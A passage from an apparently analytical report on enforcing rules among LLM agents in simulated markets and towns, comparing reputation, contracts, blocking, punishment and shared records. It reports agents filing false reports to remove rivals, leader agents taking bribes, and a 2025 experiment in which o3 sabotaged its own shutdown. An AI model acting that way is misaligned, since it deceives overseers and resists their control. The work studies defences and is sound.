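Reputation scores alone did not help. Every agent began with a perfect score of 1.0, and each new trade counted for only a tenth of the updated score, so a saboteur that cheated five times in a row would still have had a score of 0.59.

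Ng and Shen attribute the poor results of peer sanctions to second-order free-riding, and those of the court to its fees. A victim gains 2 after the fee if it wins its case and loses 3 if it doesn't, so complaining is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 60%. The court checked complaints against a public ledger, so most real victims should have had at least that chance, but few cheats faced a complaint.

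These explanations are incomplete. If agents had simply ignored the sanctions and the court, they should have earned about as much as with communication alone, but they earned far less, even in the first 50 rounds, when there were no saboteurs. Agents may have harmed one another with the sanctions, since each unit spent on punishment destroys 4 units in total. But Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so chance may also have contributed.

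The second phase of the experiment suggests how much results can vary. Ng and Shen replaced the programmed saboteurs with language-model agents told to harm the honest traders, and improved their instructions over six versions. The strongest version cut honest agents' earnings under mediation by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350, and the market did not collapse. But the first version raised earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen attribute this to the extra trading those saboteurs brought, but if chance can also produce a change that large, the regulator's 7% advantage over communication alone means little. They also tested these attacks only on mediation, so it is unclear whether mediation withstands them better than the other arrangements do.

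### Four mechanisms in simpler games

*CoopEval* compares mechanisms in short games with two or three players, and it reached a different conclusion about contracts. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price. Six models played in every combination, each told to maximise its own points.

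*CoopEval* includes a proof that all four mechanisms can make cooperation an equilibrium. Its prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs used earlier for two trading partners: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose victim gets nothing. Cooperation can work as follows:

- **Repetition.** The threat of retaliation is enough if the chance of another round is at least 50%, as it was for the trading partners. The experiment set it at 80%.
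- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's history and can defect against anyone who has lost their good standing.
- **Mediation.** The mediator cooperates for both players if both use it, and defects on behalf of a player that uses it alone. If the other player uses the mediator, joining it earns 2 and staying out earns at most 1.
- **Contracts.** The players agree that anyone who cooperates collects a payment, say 2, from the other player. Two cooperators' payments cancel out. Cooperating now earns 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.

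The proof does not rule out everyone defecting, which is also an equilibrium, for instance if each player expects the others to reject any contract. The table shows how much the models earned in the experiments, not how often they cooperated. A score of 0% means that players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means that they earned what they would if everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After higher-earning models spread |
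|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own history | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the histories of past partners too | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. This selection removes the remaining cooperators when there is no mechanism, but removes the models that fail to cooperate when there is repetition, mediation or contracts. Contracts beat mediation at first mainly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often did not use the mediator even when it was in their interest. The difference disappeared once those models became rare.

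Reputation did worst, although in theory it can support cooperation as well as the others. More information about past partners made the results slightly worse, and models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. A platform that relies on traders to interpret one another's records may therefore get less cooperation than the theory predicts.

The success of contracts is evidence for punishment as much as for prevention, because a player can still defect but then has to pay. The penalty F is 2, the gain g is 1, and the chance of paying q is 1 because the software always collects. The models were also told about the payments before they chose, so automatic fines may work on language models if the agent's prompt spells them out.

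### Why contracts failed in the marketplace

Contracts in the marketplace also carried an automatic penalty, yet honest agents earned less with them than with communication alone. Partners rejected or ignored 30% of the 4,817 contracts that agents drew up, and agents broke 21% of those that came due. With contracts, agents completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk.

One difference is that contracts took more effort in the marketplace than in *CoopEval*. In *CoopEval*, players voted once on a contract and then played a single game under it. In the marketplace, agents had to propose, review, sign and carry out a separate contract for each trade, while losing a fifth of their goods every round. Mediation took a single action per trade and did well in both experiments.

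Agents in the marketplace also had a good alternative to contracts. Without a mechanism, the models in *CoopEval* defected almost every time, so a contract could greatly increase cooperation. In the marketplace, each agent could trade repeatedly with seven to nine neighbours and see how often each had cheated. Even with communication alone, agents therefore had repeated interactions, which supported a good deal of cooperation in *CoopEval*. An honest pair that trusted each other gained nothing from a contract and risked a penalty.

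The penalty may also have been too small. It was a flat 6, twice the value of one unit to an agent that needed it, so it could deter cheating on a single unit but not necessarily on a larger order. It could not deter saboteurs. The two experiments also used different models, so they can't show how much each of these differences mattered.

### Crime in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared blocking and punishment in their own version of Emergence World, the simulated town with no standing enforcer. Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping protocol they tested, and all three designed its system of rules. To limit the effect of this conflict of interest, they registered their hypotheses in advance, reported every run and published their data.

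Ten agents, all running the same Grok model, lived in each town for two or three simulated days and took one turn an hour. They had 39 tools, including four for committing crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. In some towns, the protocol signed and stored every action, and in some of those towns it also blocked forbidden actions.

In the first study, the three towns that blocked all crime had none, and the software refused 87 attempts. Towns with no enforcement averaged 12 crimes. Signing every action without using the record made little difference, and those towns averaged 9. Blocking crime did not guarantee survival, since one of the crime-free towns collapsed when seven agents ran out of energy. Other towns allowed a limited number of each crime. In one of these, agents that had used up their allowance for intimidation moved on to punching, so a designer also has to block the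 substitutes for a harmful act.

The second study made crime profitable and added punishment. The five towns that blocked crime again had no crime. The five with no enforcement had 191 crimes in total, and the towns with punishment had more, about 260 under each of two systems of proof. But the study barely tested deterrence, because agents could report a crime only at the police station and few went there. Agents reported 16% of crimes under one system and 4% under the other.

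In the third study, agents could file reports from anywhere. Each system of proof ran in five towns:

| | Proof from witnesses | Proof from signed records |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Proven reports per 100 crimes | 14 | 31 |
| Sanctions followed by another crime from the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

The simulation's rules largely determined the gap between 42% and 92%. Without signed records, the software decided at random whether a report succeeded, using the rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action over each type of crime. It did not assess any witness's evidence. With signed records, every report of a real crime succeeded, and the three reports that failed did not match any crime. The result shows how much certain proof could add to a police force with those rates of legal action, but not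 how reliable AI witnesses are.

Even certain proof left most crimes unpunished, because agents reported only a third of them. Intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, and a proven report cost it 210. With signed records, the expected penalty was about

0.33 × 210 = 69,

which is less than 80. With witnesses, 48.6% of reported intimidations led to a penalty, so the expected cost was only about 34. Crime therefore still paid under both systems. To deter it at that rate of reporting, the penalty would have had to exceed 242 with signed records and about 500 with witnesses. Alternatively, at a penalty of 210 and with certain proof, victims and witnesses would have had to report more than 38% of crimes.

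So the study doesn't show that an adequate fine would have failed. But the sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. The typical offender committed its next crime one hour later, on its next turn. Eight sanctions were followed by no further crime from the offender, but seven of those came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left to reoffend.

A single character, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its owner had instructed it, through its profile, to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict instead of something to avoid. Punishing an agent for following its owner's instructions is unlikely to work unless the punishment also affects the owner. Anchor also made most of the attempts that were refused,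 but these harmed nobody.

The other nine agents may have responded to the threat. In the second study, they committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 with witness proof and 9 with signed records. In the third, they committed 28 with witnesses and 11 with signed records. Crime was still profitable on average, so they were probably not calculating the expected fine. The wording of their prompts may have influenced them, because agents in the towns with signed records read that "a reported crime is always proven", while the others read only that it might be. The study can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of that sentence.

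Punishment also led to retaliation, which blocking avoided. In the third study, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, much as people in Nikiforakis's experiment retaliated against those who punished them.

### Combining the two

Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum expect most institutions to block violations of a few rules and punish violations of the rest. If S is the full set of rules, they write this as

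Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S)),

where S \ Regiment(S) means the rules that remain after removing those the designer can make unbreakable. The remaining rules need enforcers, who might neglect their duty. Grossi and colleagues thought that one layer of enforcement would be enough in a software institution, because its designer could program the enforcers to do their duty. They added that this would no longer hold if institutions hired outside agents for the job. A platform that uses another company's language model to settle disputes is already close to that situation.

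On the glove platform, this could mean escrow for payments and automatic fines for late delivery. Deciding whether a description is misleading requires judgement, so the platform has to rely on complaints and penalties. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divide enforcement similarly, blocking actions that must never happen and punishing those that software can't refuse in advance.

An override can allow justified exceptions. Some hospital record systems let a doctor open a restricted file in an emergency, and somebody reviews the decision afterwards. The platform could likewise let a seller ship gloves with an expired certificate if the seller declares an emergency and leaves a deposit. But an override works only if the platform can also punish its misuse, because sellers would otherwise declare emergencies whenever it suited them.

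## What happens when the enforcer is dishonest or can be misused?

In most of these experiments, the researchers ran the software that blocked violations and judged reports, so it was honest. On an open platform, that job may go to a company with its own agents in the market, or to another language model, and nobody can guarantee how either will behave. Locke made this objection to Hobbes, and appointing a second enforcer to watch the first doesn't answer it, because nobody can guarantee how the second will behave either. Experiments from the second half of 2026 tested three ways enforcement can go wrong: agents file false reports against rivals, the agent with the power to punish takes bribes, or the company that hosts the platform cheats.

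### False reports against rivals

Ye and Steinhardt built three competitive environments. In one, agents advertise products on social media and compete for simulated users' votes. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and users pick the better reply. In the third, fishing businesses share a lake whose stock recovers only if they leave enough fish. Each run lasted 15 rounds. The agents' prompts contained rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising policies.

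Each population was half good agents and half bad. The bad agents were mainly copies of the model trained on bad advice and insecure code, and the good ones were copies of its well-trained counterpart. In other versions, the researchers made agents bad through prompts, which ranged from instructions to win at all costs to explicit instructions to use reports as a weapon.

Any agent could report another, and at first a single report removed the reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run. Among the advertisers and chatbots, bad agents filed false reports, so good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told the bad agents to do this, and some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor.

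In the fishery, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because the agents were acting strategically. Removing any advertiser leaves more votes for the rest, whereas a fishing business gains most by removing whoever overfishes. Agents told to win at all costs were less selective, and got most of the fishing businesses removed within three rounds by making false reports.

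### Scoring the reporters

Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports. The scores below measure how well each method removed violators without removing compliant agents, and a score of 1 is no better than chance. The first three score columns are for the agents trained on bad data. The last column gives each method's lowest score across 12 settings, one for each combination of the three environments and four kinds of bad agent.

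| Method | How it handles a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | Removes the target only if a small language model finds a clear violation | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | As Checked, but removes the reporter if the report fails the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
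| RepVote | Weighs reports by each reporter's reliability, and checks the target once their combined weight is high enough | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote, but each further false report costs the reporter more | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire did best against agents that openly abused reporting, because their false reports got them removed. But it also removed good agents that made an honest mistake, and it did worse than chance among the chatbots trained on bad data. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, so it is the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents it will face.

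Both reliability methods give a new agent a score of 2/3. If the checker has accepted v of an agent's reports and rejected w of them, the score becomes

(2 + v) / (3 + v + P),

where P is the penalty for rejected reports. RepVote sets P = w. EscRepVote sets P = 3 × (1 + 2 + … + w), so the first false report adds 3 to the penalty, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. For an agent with two valid reports and two false ones, the scores are

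RepVote: (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 2) = 4/7, or about 0.57;

EscRepVote: (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 9) = 4/14, or about 0.29.

The checker examines a target once its reporters' scores add up to 2/3. A newcomer's score is high enough to trigger a check alone, but it takes two agents if each has a score of 4/7, or three if each has a score of 4/14.

Under the simple rule, an agent can file one false report for every two valid ones and never fall below its starting score. If it files 300 reports, 100 can be false under the simple rule, but only nine can be false under the escalating rule.

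Over many reports, escalation gives honest agents low scores for occasional mistakes, a drawback that would not show up in 15 rounds. An honest agent that is wrong in 5% of its reports has a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. A permanent platform would have to let old mistakes expire, or it would end up ignoring its most active honest reporters. A dishonest reporter can reset its score to 2/3 by returning under a new name.

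In what Ye and Steinhardt call peer supervision, the peers only supply reports, and a central checker decides which reports are true. Those decisions determine which agents the platform removes and whose reliability falls. The checker was less than a hundredth of the size of the main model it judged, and it was given only the target's recent actions and the reporter's explanation. An agent might write an explanation to manipulate the checker. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not test attacks on it.

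A checker may also have no way to verify a claim. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yu, 2026) considers product claims that only the seller can confirm, such as where a material came from. The platform never learns whether these claims are true, so it has to base its penalties on complaints alone, and it can't tell which individual complaints are false.

Reliability scores are also less effective at deterring false reports from an agent that is about to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) probed sellers' intentions in a market that relied only on reputation and found that every seller planned to exploit the end of the game. A reporter could likewise use its good reputation to get one last false report believed before leaving.

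### Leaders who take bribes

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) studied what happens when agents can bribe the one that punishes them. They ran 4,320 games, each with five agents and 15 rounds. In every round, each agent received 10 points and could contribute any number of them to a shared fund. One agent was the leader throughout the game and could fine the others without losing points itself. In some versions, members could also offer the leader a bribe with a private note. The leader could take the bribe and still fine the member.

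Bribes worked on leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers told every leader to maximise its own earnings, and gave some of them a further responsibility for the group's earnings. The table shows the average fine for members who contributed nothing:

| Leader's instructions | Free-rider offered no payment | Free-rider offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
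| Also maximise the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Depending on the version, a contributor got back 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 of each point it contributed, so a member that kept all 10 points gained 7, 5 or 3. The average fine of 7.7 is larger than any of these gains. But a member that offered a bribe of 1 point and received a fine of 1.8 lost only 2.8, less than the smallest gain. These fines are averages over many games, and members chose whether to offer a payment, so the comparison can't prove that the bribes caused the leniency. However, when members were free to make offers that nobody else could see, those that offered payments received smaller fines at every level of contribution.

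Members also responded to what the leader did. When an offer went unpunished, the member free-rode and offered another payment in the next round 75% to 83% of the time. When the leader turned an offer down, the member contributed 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the next round. Allowing payments reduced the earnings of Luna groups by 5.5% to 8.4%.

Telling Luna leaders to serve the group did not make them good enforcers. Even without a bribe, their average fine was too small to make free-riding unprofitable. They may have been reluctant to punish because every fine destroys points that count towards the group's earnings.

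Members of Claude Haiku 5.5 groups hardly ever offered bribes, but their leaders still punished badly. Without payments, groups earned 83 points a round under self-interested leaders, 75 under leaders also told to consider the group, and 66 under leaders told to put the group first. A group in which nobody contributes earns 50. Allowing payments also reduced earnings by 11.5% under the self-interested leaders, who imposed about a quarter more in fines while contributions fell. So even an honest enforcer can waste much of the benefit of cooperation by punishing the wrong amount.

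### Does disclosure keep a leader honest?

Publishing what an official does is a common remedy for corruption, but it had mixed effects in these games. With disclosure, every agent could see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. In a further set of games, Baltaji and Varshney replaced one member with a script that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point in every round. The table shows how disclosure changed group earnings:

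| | Leader maximises own earnings | Leader also considers the group | Leader puts the group first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −7.3% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No clear change | No clear change | +9.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with the scripted briber | −15.2% | −12.4% | No clear change |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with the scripted briber | −4.5% | −6.1% | −8.6% |

In the Luna groups with a scripted briber, disclosure increased the other members' offers to the leader by 9 to 16 times. Under the first two kinds of leader, it also cut their contributions by about half. Members had probably learned from the published record that a single point could buy leniency. The Haiku members did not start offering bribes, but they contributed less under two of the three kinds of leader, perhaps because they could see that one member never contributed.

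Members could see that a leader was corrupt but could not replace it, appeal against it or reduce its powers, so the experiment tested disclosure without any means of acting on it. It also published the members' conduct together with the leader's, so it is unclear which disclosure did the damage. A platform could publish only the enforcer's decisions, which might avoid revealing how often traders free-ride.

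### Can agents vote out a bad manager?

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds, with a manager who could reward and punish. Every five rounds, after campaign speeches and private messages, the agents voted on which of them should be manager. The six models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3, are now old, and the researchers ran each version of the game only two to five times.

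Elections rarely replaced the manager. In groups running on a single model, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. In mixed groups, the manager changed in 4 of 48 elections, with Grok and Claude taking the job from each other. Seyedin and colleagues found that challengers split the opposition vote, so the incumbent could win without a majority. But agents in the mixed groups were already contributing in at least 99% of cases, so they had little reason to want a new manager. A fairer test would put a plainly corrupt manager up for re-election.

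A salary gives an enforcer a reason to do the work, but it also encourages agents to trade favours for the position. When the manager was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen agents made private deals for votes. When the job paid 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents made them too, and only GPT-4o agents never did. The two sides kept only 18% of the deals the researchers could trace.

Making punishments public mostly helped in this study. When everyone could see whom the manager had punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents never broke a promise about how much they would contribute. When the manager punished anonymously, they broke between 2% and 4% of their promises. DeepSeek agents kept their promises in both cases, while Qwen agents broke about a fifth of theirs in both. These effects are small and come from few runs, which included no scripted briber to show the other agents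 that they could gain from corruption.

Seyedin and colleagues also credit managers with a larger effect than the data support. They report that Grok agents cooperated 16% of the time on their own and 100% of the time under a manager. But the groups with managers could also talk, and in a separate test, talking without a manager raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%.

### A host that cheats

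A leader who takes bribes still works within rules that somebody else applies, but the company that runs a platform may control the rules, the log and the verdicts. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this case in the fourth study of their simulated town. In the first three studies, they ran all the enforcement themselves and did so honestly.

The ten agents belonged to three organisations, A, B and C. C owned Anchor, the agent that had committed most of the crime in the earlier studies. There were four arrangements, with five runs of each. The rules in all four called for blocking every crime, and agents could report any that got through. In two arrangements, C hosted the platform, so it ran the software that blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other two, the organisations used a shared record instead of a host.

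The host was honest in one arrangement and cheated in another. The researchers scripted the cheating, so it did not depend on any model's decisions. C let its own agents' crimes through, deleted them from the log, and had its agents file a false report against A or B every four hours. C attempted the same cheats in one of the arrangements with a shared record.

| | Crimes | Agents' own complaints upheld | Scripted false reports upheld |
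|---|---|---|---|
| Honest central host | 0 | No crimes to prove | None filed |
| Cheating central host | 71 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | No crimes to prove | None filed |
| Shared record, C cheats | 0 | No crimes to prove | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. Those agents filed 15 of the 42 complaints, and the host ignored these as well. Each of the 55 false reports led to a sanction against an innocent agent of A or B.

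With the shared record, every action was a signed entry that each organisation checked with its own software. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) describes this method. A short signed document states which entries are valid, and each party applies it for itself to the entries it holds, so nobody has to trust a server or another party's software. An action took effect only if every organisation except the acting agent's approved it. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's confirmed that the crime was in the record. C could therefore never approve its own agents' crimes, and its false reports failed because an honest organisation could find no such crime.

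The agents showed no sign of the resistance to a dishonest host that Locke relied on, though they had only two simulated days in which to notice the dishonesty. The researchers had expected A's and B's agents to stop filing complaints that had no effect, but these agents filed 3 on the first day and 24 on the second. Nobody proposed removing any of C's agents, although the town's rules allowed it.

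### What the cheating host did not try

The shared record and the central host did equally well when the host was honest, so the experiment does not show that a shared record is better in general. The failure under the cheating host and the success of the shared record also followed directly from the researchers' rules, and the researchers treated both outcomes as checks on the set-up rather than discoveries.

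Much of the protection came from the rule that no organisation could judge its own agents. A central platform could adopt the same rule by sending cases involving its own agents to an outside judge. The judge would need a copy of the log that the platform could not alter.

Both arrangements also relied on the simulation's engine, which no agent could attack, to count the approvals, carry out the actions and apply the sanctions correctly. If C had controlled the engine, it could have ignored the other organisations' votes. Two cheating organisations would also have been harder to resist than one. If A and C had both falsely claimed to find a crime by one of B's agents, the rule would have upheld the report unless someone had insisted on seeing that agent's signature on the entry.

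C's script never refused a valid action by A or B. A dishonest central host could refuse valid actions to block a competitor's sales, but the shared record gave every organisation the same power, because each had to consent to every action by another organisation's agent. Agents in the town die if they can't recharge, so such a veto could kill an agent.

Requiring unanimous consent makes it very hard to get a violation through, but it also makes any other action easy to block, and this risk grows as more organisations join. Suppose each of ten organisations has an independent 5% chance of being obstructive. An honest organisation's action needs the consent of the nine others, so the chance that at least one obstructs it is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37%. With a single host, the chance would be 5%.

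### How many dishonest parties can a shared record tolerate?

A group can avoid vetoes by not requiring every member to approve an action, but then it has to limit what dishonest members can do together. Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out the classical limit in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They imagined generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, and the loyal ones must still agree on the same plan.

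Without signed messages, three parties can't guarantee agreement if one of them is dishonest. Suppose companies A, B and C each keep a list of suspended sellers. A tells B that a seller is suspended, but C tells B that A said the opposite. Either C is lying or A told them different things, and B can't tell which.

A fourth company, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A told them, and each adopts the majority version. If only C lies, B and D still hear the true version twice. If A gave them different versions, all three compare the same set of messages and reach the same answer. In general, n parties can tolerate f dishonest ones only if

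n ≥ 3f + 1.

Four parties can therefore tolerate one dishonest member, seven can tolerate two, and 100 can tolerate 33.

Signatures help because C can no longer misreport what A said. Lamport and colleagues showed that with signatures, the honest parties can agree no matter how many others are dishonest. But their proof assumes a party can tell when a message is missing. On the internet, a late message looks the same as one that nobody sent, so a system that has to keep working through delays needs 3f + 1 parties even with signatures.

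Suppose three organisations, A, B and C, approve payments. C has 10 tokens and signs two entries, one paying them to a glove seller and the other paying the same tokens to a courier. Each entry is valid by itself. If any two organisations can approve a payment, C can approve the first with A and the second with B before A and B compare their records. If all three must approve, C can't spend the tokens twice, but it can block everyone else's payments by withholding its approval.

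With four organisations, an entry can require approval from any three. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one honest organisation belongs to both, and it won't approve both payments. The three honest organisations can also approve valid entries without C. In general, if up to f of n parties are dishonest, approval can't require more than n − f parties, because the dishonest ones may never answer. Two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. That number must be greater than f to guarantee that at least one shared member is honest, so n must be greater than 3f.

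By this standard, the three organisations in the simulated town were too few to tolerate even one dishonest member. They managed anyway because C never obstructed the others and the engine that counted their votes was honest.

Fewer parties are needed if they might fail but would never lie. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives 2f + 1 as the number of parties needed to tolerate f that stop working, and applies the same formula to language models by treating their errors as honest mistakes. That may be reasonable for one company's own agents, but not for traders that could profit from a false vote.

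The formula also assumes that the members can count the parties. A company that joins under ten names has ten votes, so the members need a reliable way to identify one another before they can set a limit on f. The limit also doesn't protect them if many members fail together, as they might if all their checkers ran on the same flawed model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the number of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads, whereas the classical theory fixes that number in advance.

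Honest parties must also follow the procedure exactly, which is easy for software that checks a signature or a balance but not for a language model. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents running on small Qwen3 models tried to agree on a number and had no stake in which one they chose. Larger groups had more trouble agreeing even when every member was honest, and one dishonest agent was enough to make agreement collapse. It is therefore safer to let ordinary software keep a shared record and apply its fixed rules, and to use language models only for disputes that need judgement, such as whether a listing is misleading.

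Like any other monitor, even a record that tolerates many dishonest parties can fail to detect a false entry. If a courier signs for an empty box as if it were full, every honest organisation will hold an identical copy of that false entry.

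## Who can be sanctioned when the principal is not human?

A record with no false entries identifies the agent that cheated, but somebody still has to bear the penalty. When a selling agent delivers late, the manufacturer pays the fine, which gives its managers a reason to fix the program. Most sanctions on software agents work through the people behind them, so it is less clear what a sanction can do when the principal is not a person.

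The principal is not human in four cases. An agent may act for a company, such as the glove manufacturer. It may act for another AI agent, as when the manufacturer's program hires a second program to arrange delivery. It may run with no identifiable owner, because whoever launched it is anonymous or has given up control. Or it may pursue aims of its own, which does not require it to be conscious. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs* that an agent's goals emerge from its training, prompts and surroundings, and that nobody fully controls the mixture. An agent working for a company can therefore also have aims the company never chose.

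### What a sanction needs

A penalty deters only if four conditions hold:

- The enforcer has someone to address.
- That party keeps the same identity until the penalty arrives.
- It has something to lose.
- The prospect of losing it changes what the agent does, either because the agent weighs the penalty itself or because its principal does and can alter the agent.

A company can usually be sanctioned because it has a registered name, assets and customers, and can reprogram its agent. An agent hired by another agent may exist for a few minutes and own nothing, so the penalty has to reach a person or company further up the chain. A program without an owner may run for years and hold money, but nobody is accountable for it. An AI with its own aims could be sanctioned directly, provided it has a lasting identity and needs something the enforcer can take away.

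The available sanctions do not suit all of these cases equally well. In the table, "loss of access" means barring an agent from one service, and "removal" means shutting the agent down.

| Sanction | Acts for a company | Acts for another AI agent | No identifiable owner | Aims of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Fits if the company can pay | Fits if somebody further up the chain pays | Nobody to bill | Fits if the AI holds assets |
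| Forfeited deposit | Fits | Fits if the hiring agent pays it in advance | Protects victims, but fixed code won't respond | Fits if its aims require money |
| Loss of access | Fits if the company needs the service | Weak, because the hiring agent can send another | Limits harm if other services cooperate | Fits if it needs the service |
| Removal | Weak, because the company can launch a replacement | Weak, for the same reason | May be impossible | Stops the harm, but the AI may resist |
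| Retraining | Fits if the company or its supplier controls the model | Fits if the enforcer can reach whoever controls the model | Nobody to order it | May change the aims themselves |
| Liability of a human further up the chain | Fits managers or owners at fault | Often the best remedy, but hard to trace | No human to find, or none with control | Fits a careless developer or operator |

Retraining can work on an agent that ignores penalties, because it changes the agent's behaviour directly. But a platform needs evidence that the fault is gone before it readmits the agent, and gathering that evidence through tests is slow.

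### A deposit has to be large enough

With a deposit, the platform doesn't have to find anyone after a violation, because it already holds the money. Suppose that an agent can gain 100 tokens by cheating and the platform catches a quarter of cheats. From q × F > g, the agent must have more than

100 ÷ 0.25 = 400 tokens

at stake. An agent with only 50 tokens expects to lose 0.25 × 50 = 12.5, so cheating still earns it 87.5 on average. The platform could announce a fine of 1,000 tokens, but it could collect only 50. Even if it caught every cheat, the agent would lose only half of what it had gained. If the platform could also recover the 100 tokens, it would have to catch more than two-thirds of cheats.

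Lawyers call someone who can't pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such people have too little reason to take care and too much reason to take part in risky activities. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because it would cover losses they would never have to pay. People become judgment-proof mostly through poverty or bankruptcy, but an owner can make a software agent judgment-proof on purpose by giving it a wallet with 50 tokens and nothing else.

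A deposit also has to grow with the number of trades it secures. If an agent takes ten orders at once and can gain 100 tokens by cheating on each, a single deposit of 401 tokens can't deter it from taking 1,000 tokens and disappearing. But a deposit large enough to prevent this would keep out honest sellers with little capital. Better detection would lower the required deposit. An insurer could also guarantee the money, and would then have a reason to inspect the agent first.

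Language models sometimes ignore penalties, but even if the agent ignores the deposit, the platform can use it to compensate the victim.

### What does it mean to punish a copy?

An agent that cheats can escape its bad record by taking a new name. Software can also copy itself, which makes it unclear whom to punish. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her, so a court would have to punish Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and give Betty her own assets before a court can seize them, so the court would have to punish both.

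Copies of an AI agent may each care only about their own task, or they may share a goal. In the first case, punishing one copy does nothing to deter the rest. In the second, if the platform removes one of 100 copies, the group loses 1% of its capacity until the owner starts another.

There is a little evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues describe a 2025 Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt asked it to let "the machine" shut down, instead of itself. Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. But o3 is now an old model, and because small changes in wording affected the results, they are weak evidence of any lasting aim.

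Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a legal system might need. "Thin" identity links each action to a human principal. "Thick" identity identifies the set of AI processes that pursue the same coherent goals, however many copies or models it includes. Thin identity is enough to fine a manufacturer for what its agent did, but deterring the AI itself requires thick identity, which is much harder to establish. An owner can replace an agent's model, prompt and memory one at a time, and no technical test can determine when it has become a different agent.

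### Tying agents to accountable parties

A platform can avoid most of these puzzles by attaching every sanction to the principal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the systems this would require. Identity binding means checking who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to a registered driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when somebody needs to bring a claim.

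Each running agent could also have its own ID, which would link any sub-agents to the agent that created them. A seller then couldn't split a fraud into harmless-looking pieces and give each to a different agent without leaving a trail. Certificates could show trading partners which tools an agent can use or how closely a human supervises it.

Chan and colleagues also describe the limits of these systems. Thieves can steal IDs, leaks can expose people's identities, and less anonymity may discourage whistleblowers. Certificates can create false confidence. For example, the company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. It would also be hard to certify that an agent will never break a safety rule.

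*Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that tying agents to a liable person or organisation is currently the only practical approach, because AI has no legal status and the law attributes an agent's actions to its principal. It calls for proof that the user authorised each critical action, in a form that a third party can verify.

This may be enough for enforcement when an agent acts for a solvent company. But a named principal may be bankrupt, dead or in a country whose courts will not cooperate. Arbel and colleagues add that even a careful principal can't watch everything its agent does. They compare holding only the principal liable to a legal system in which only Walmart is liable when its employee commits murder. Making the employer pay may encourage better supervision, but the employee is in the best position to prevent the crime.

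### Several companies' agents, one harm

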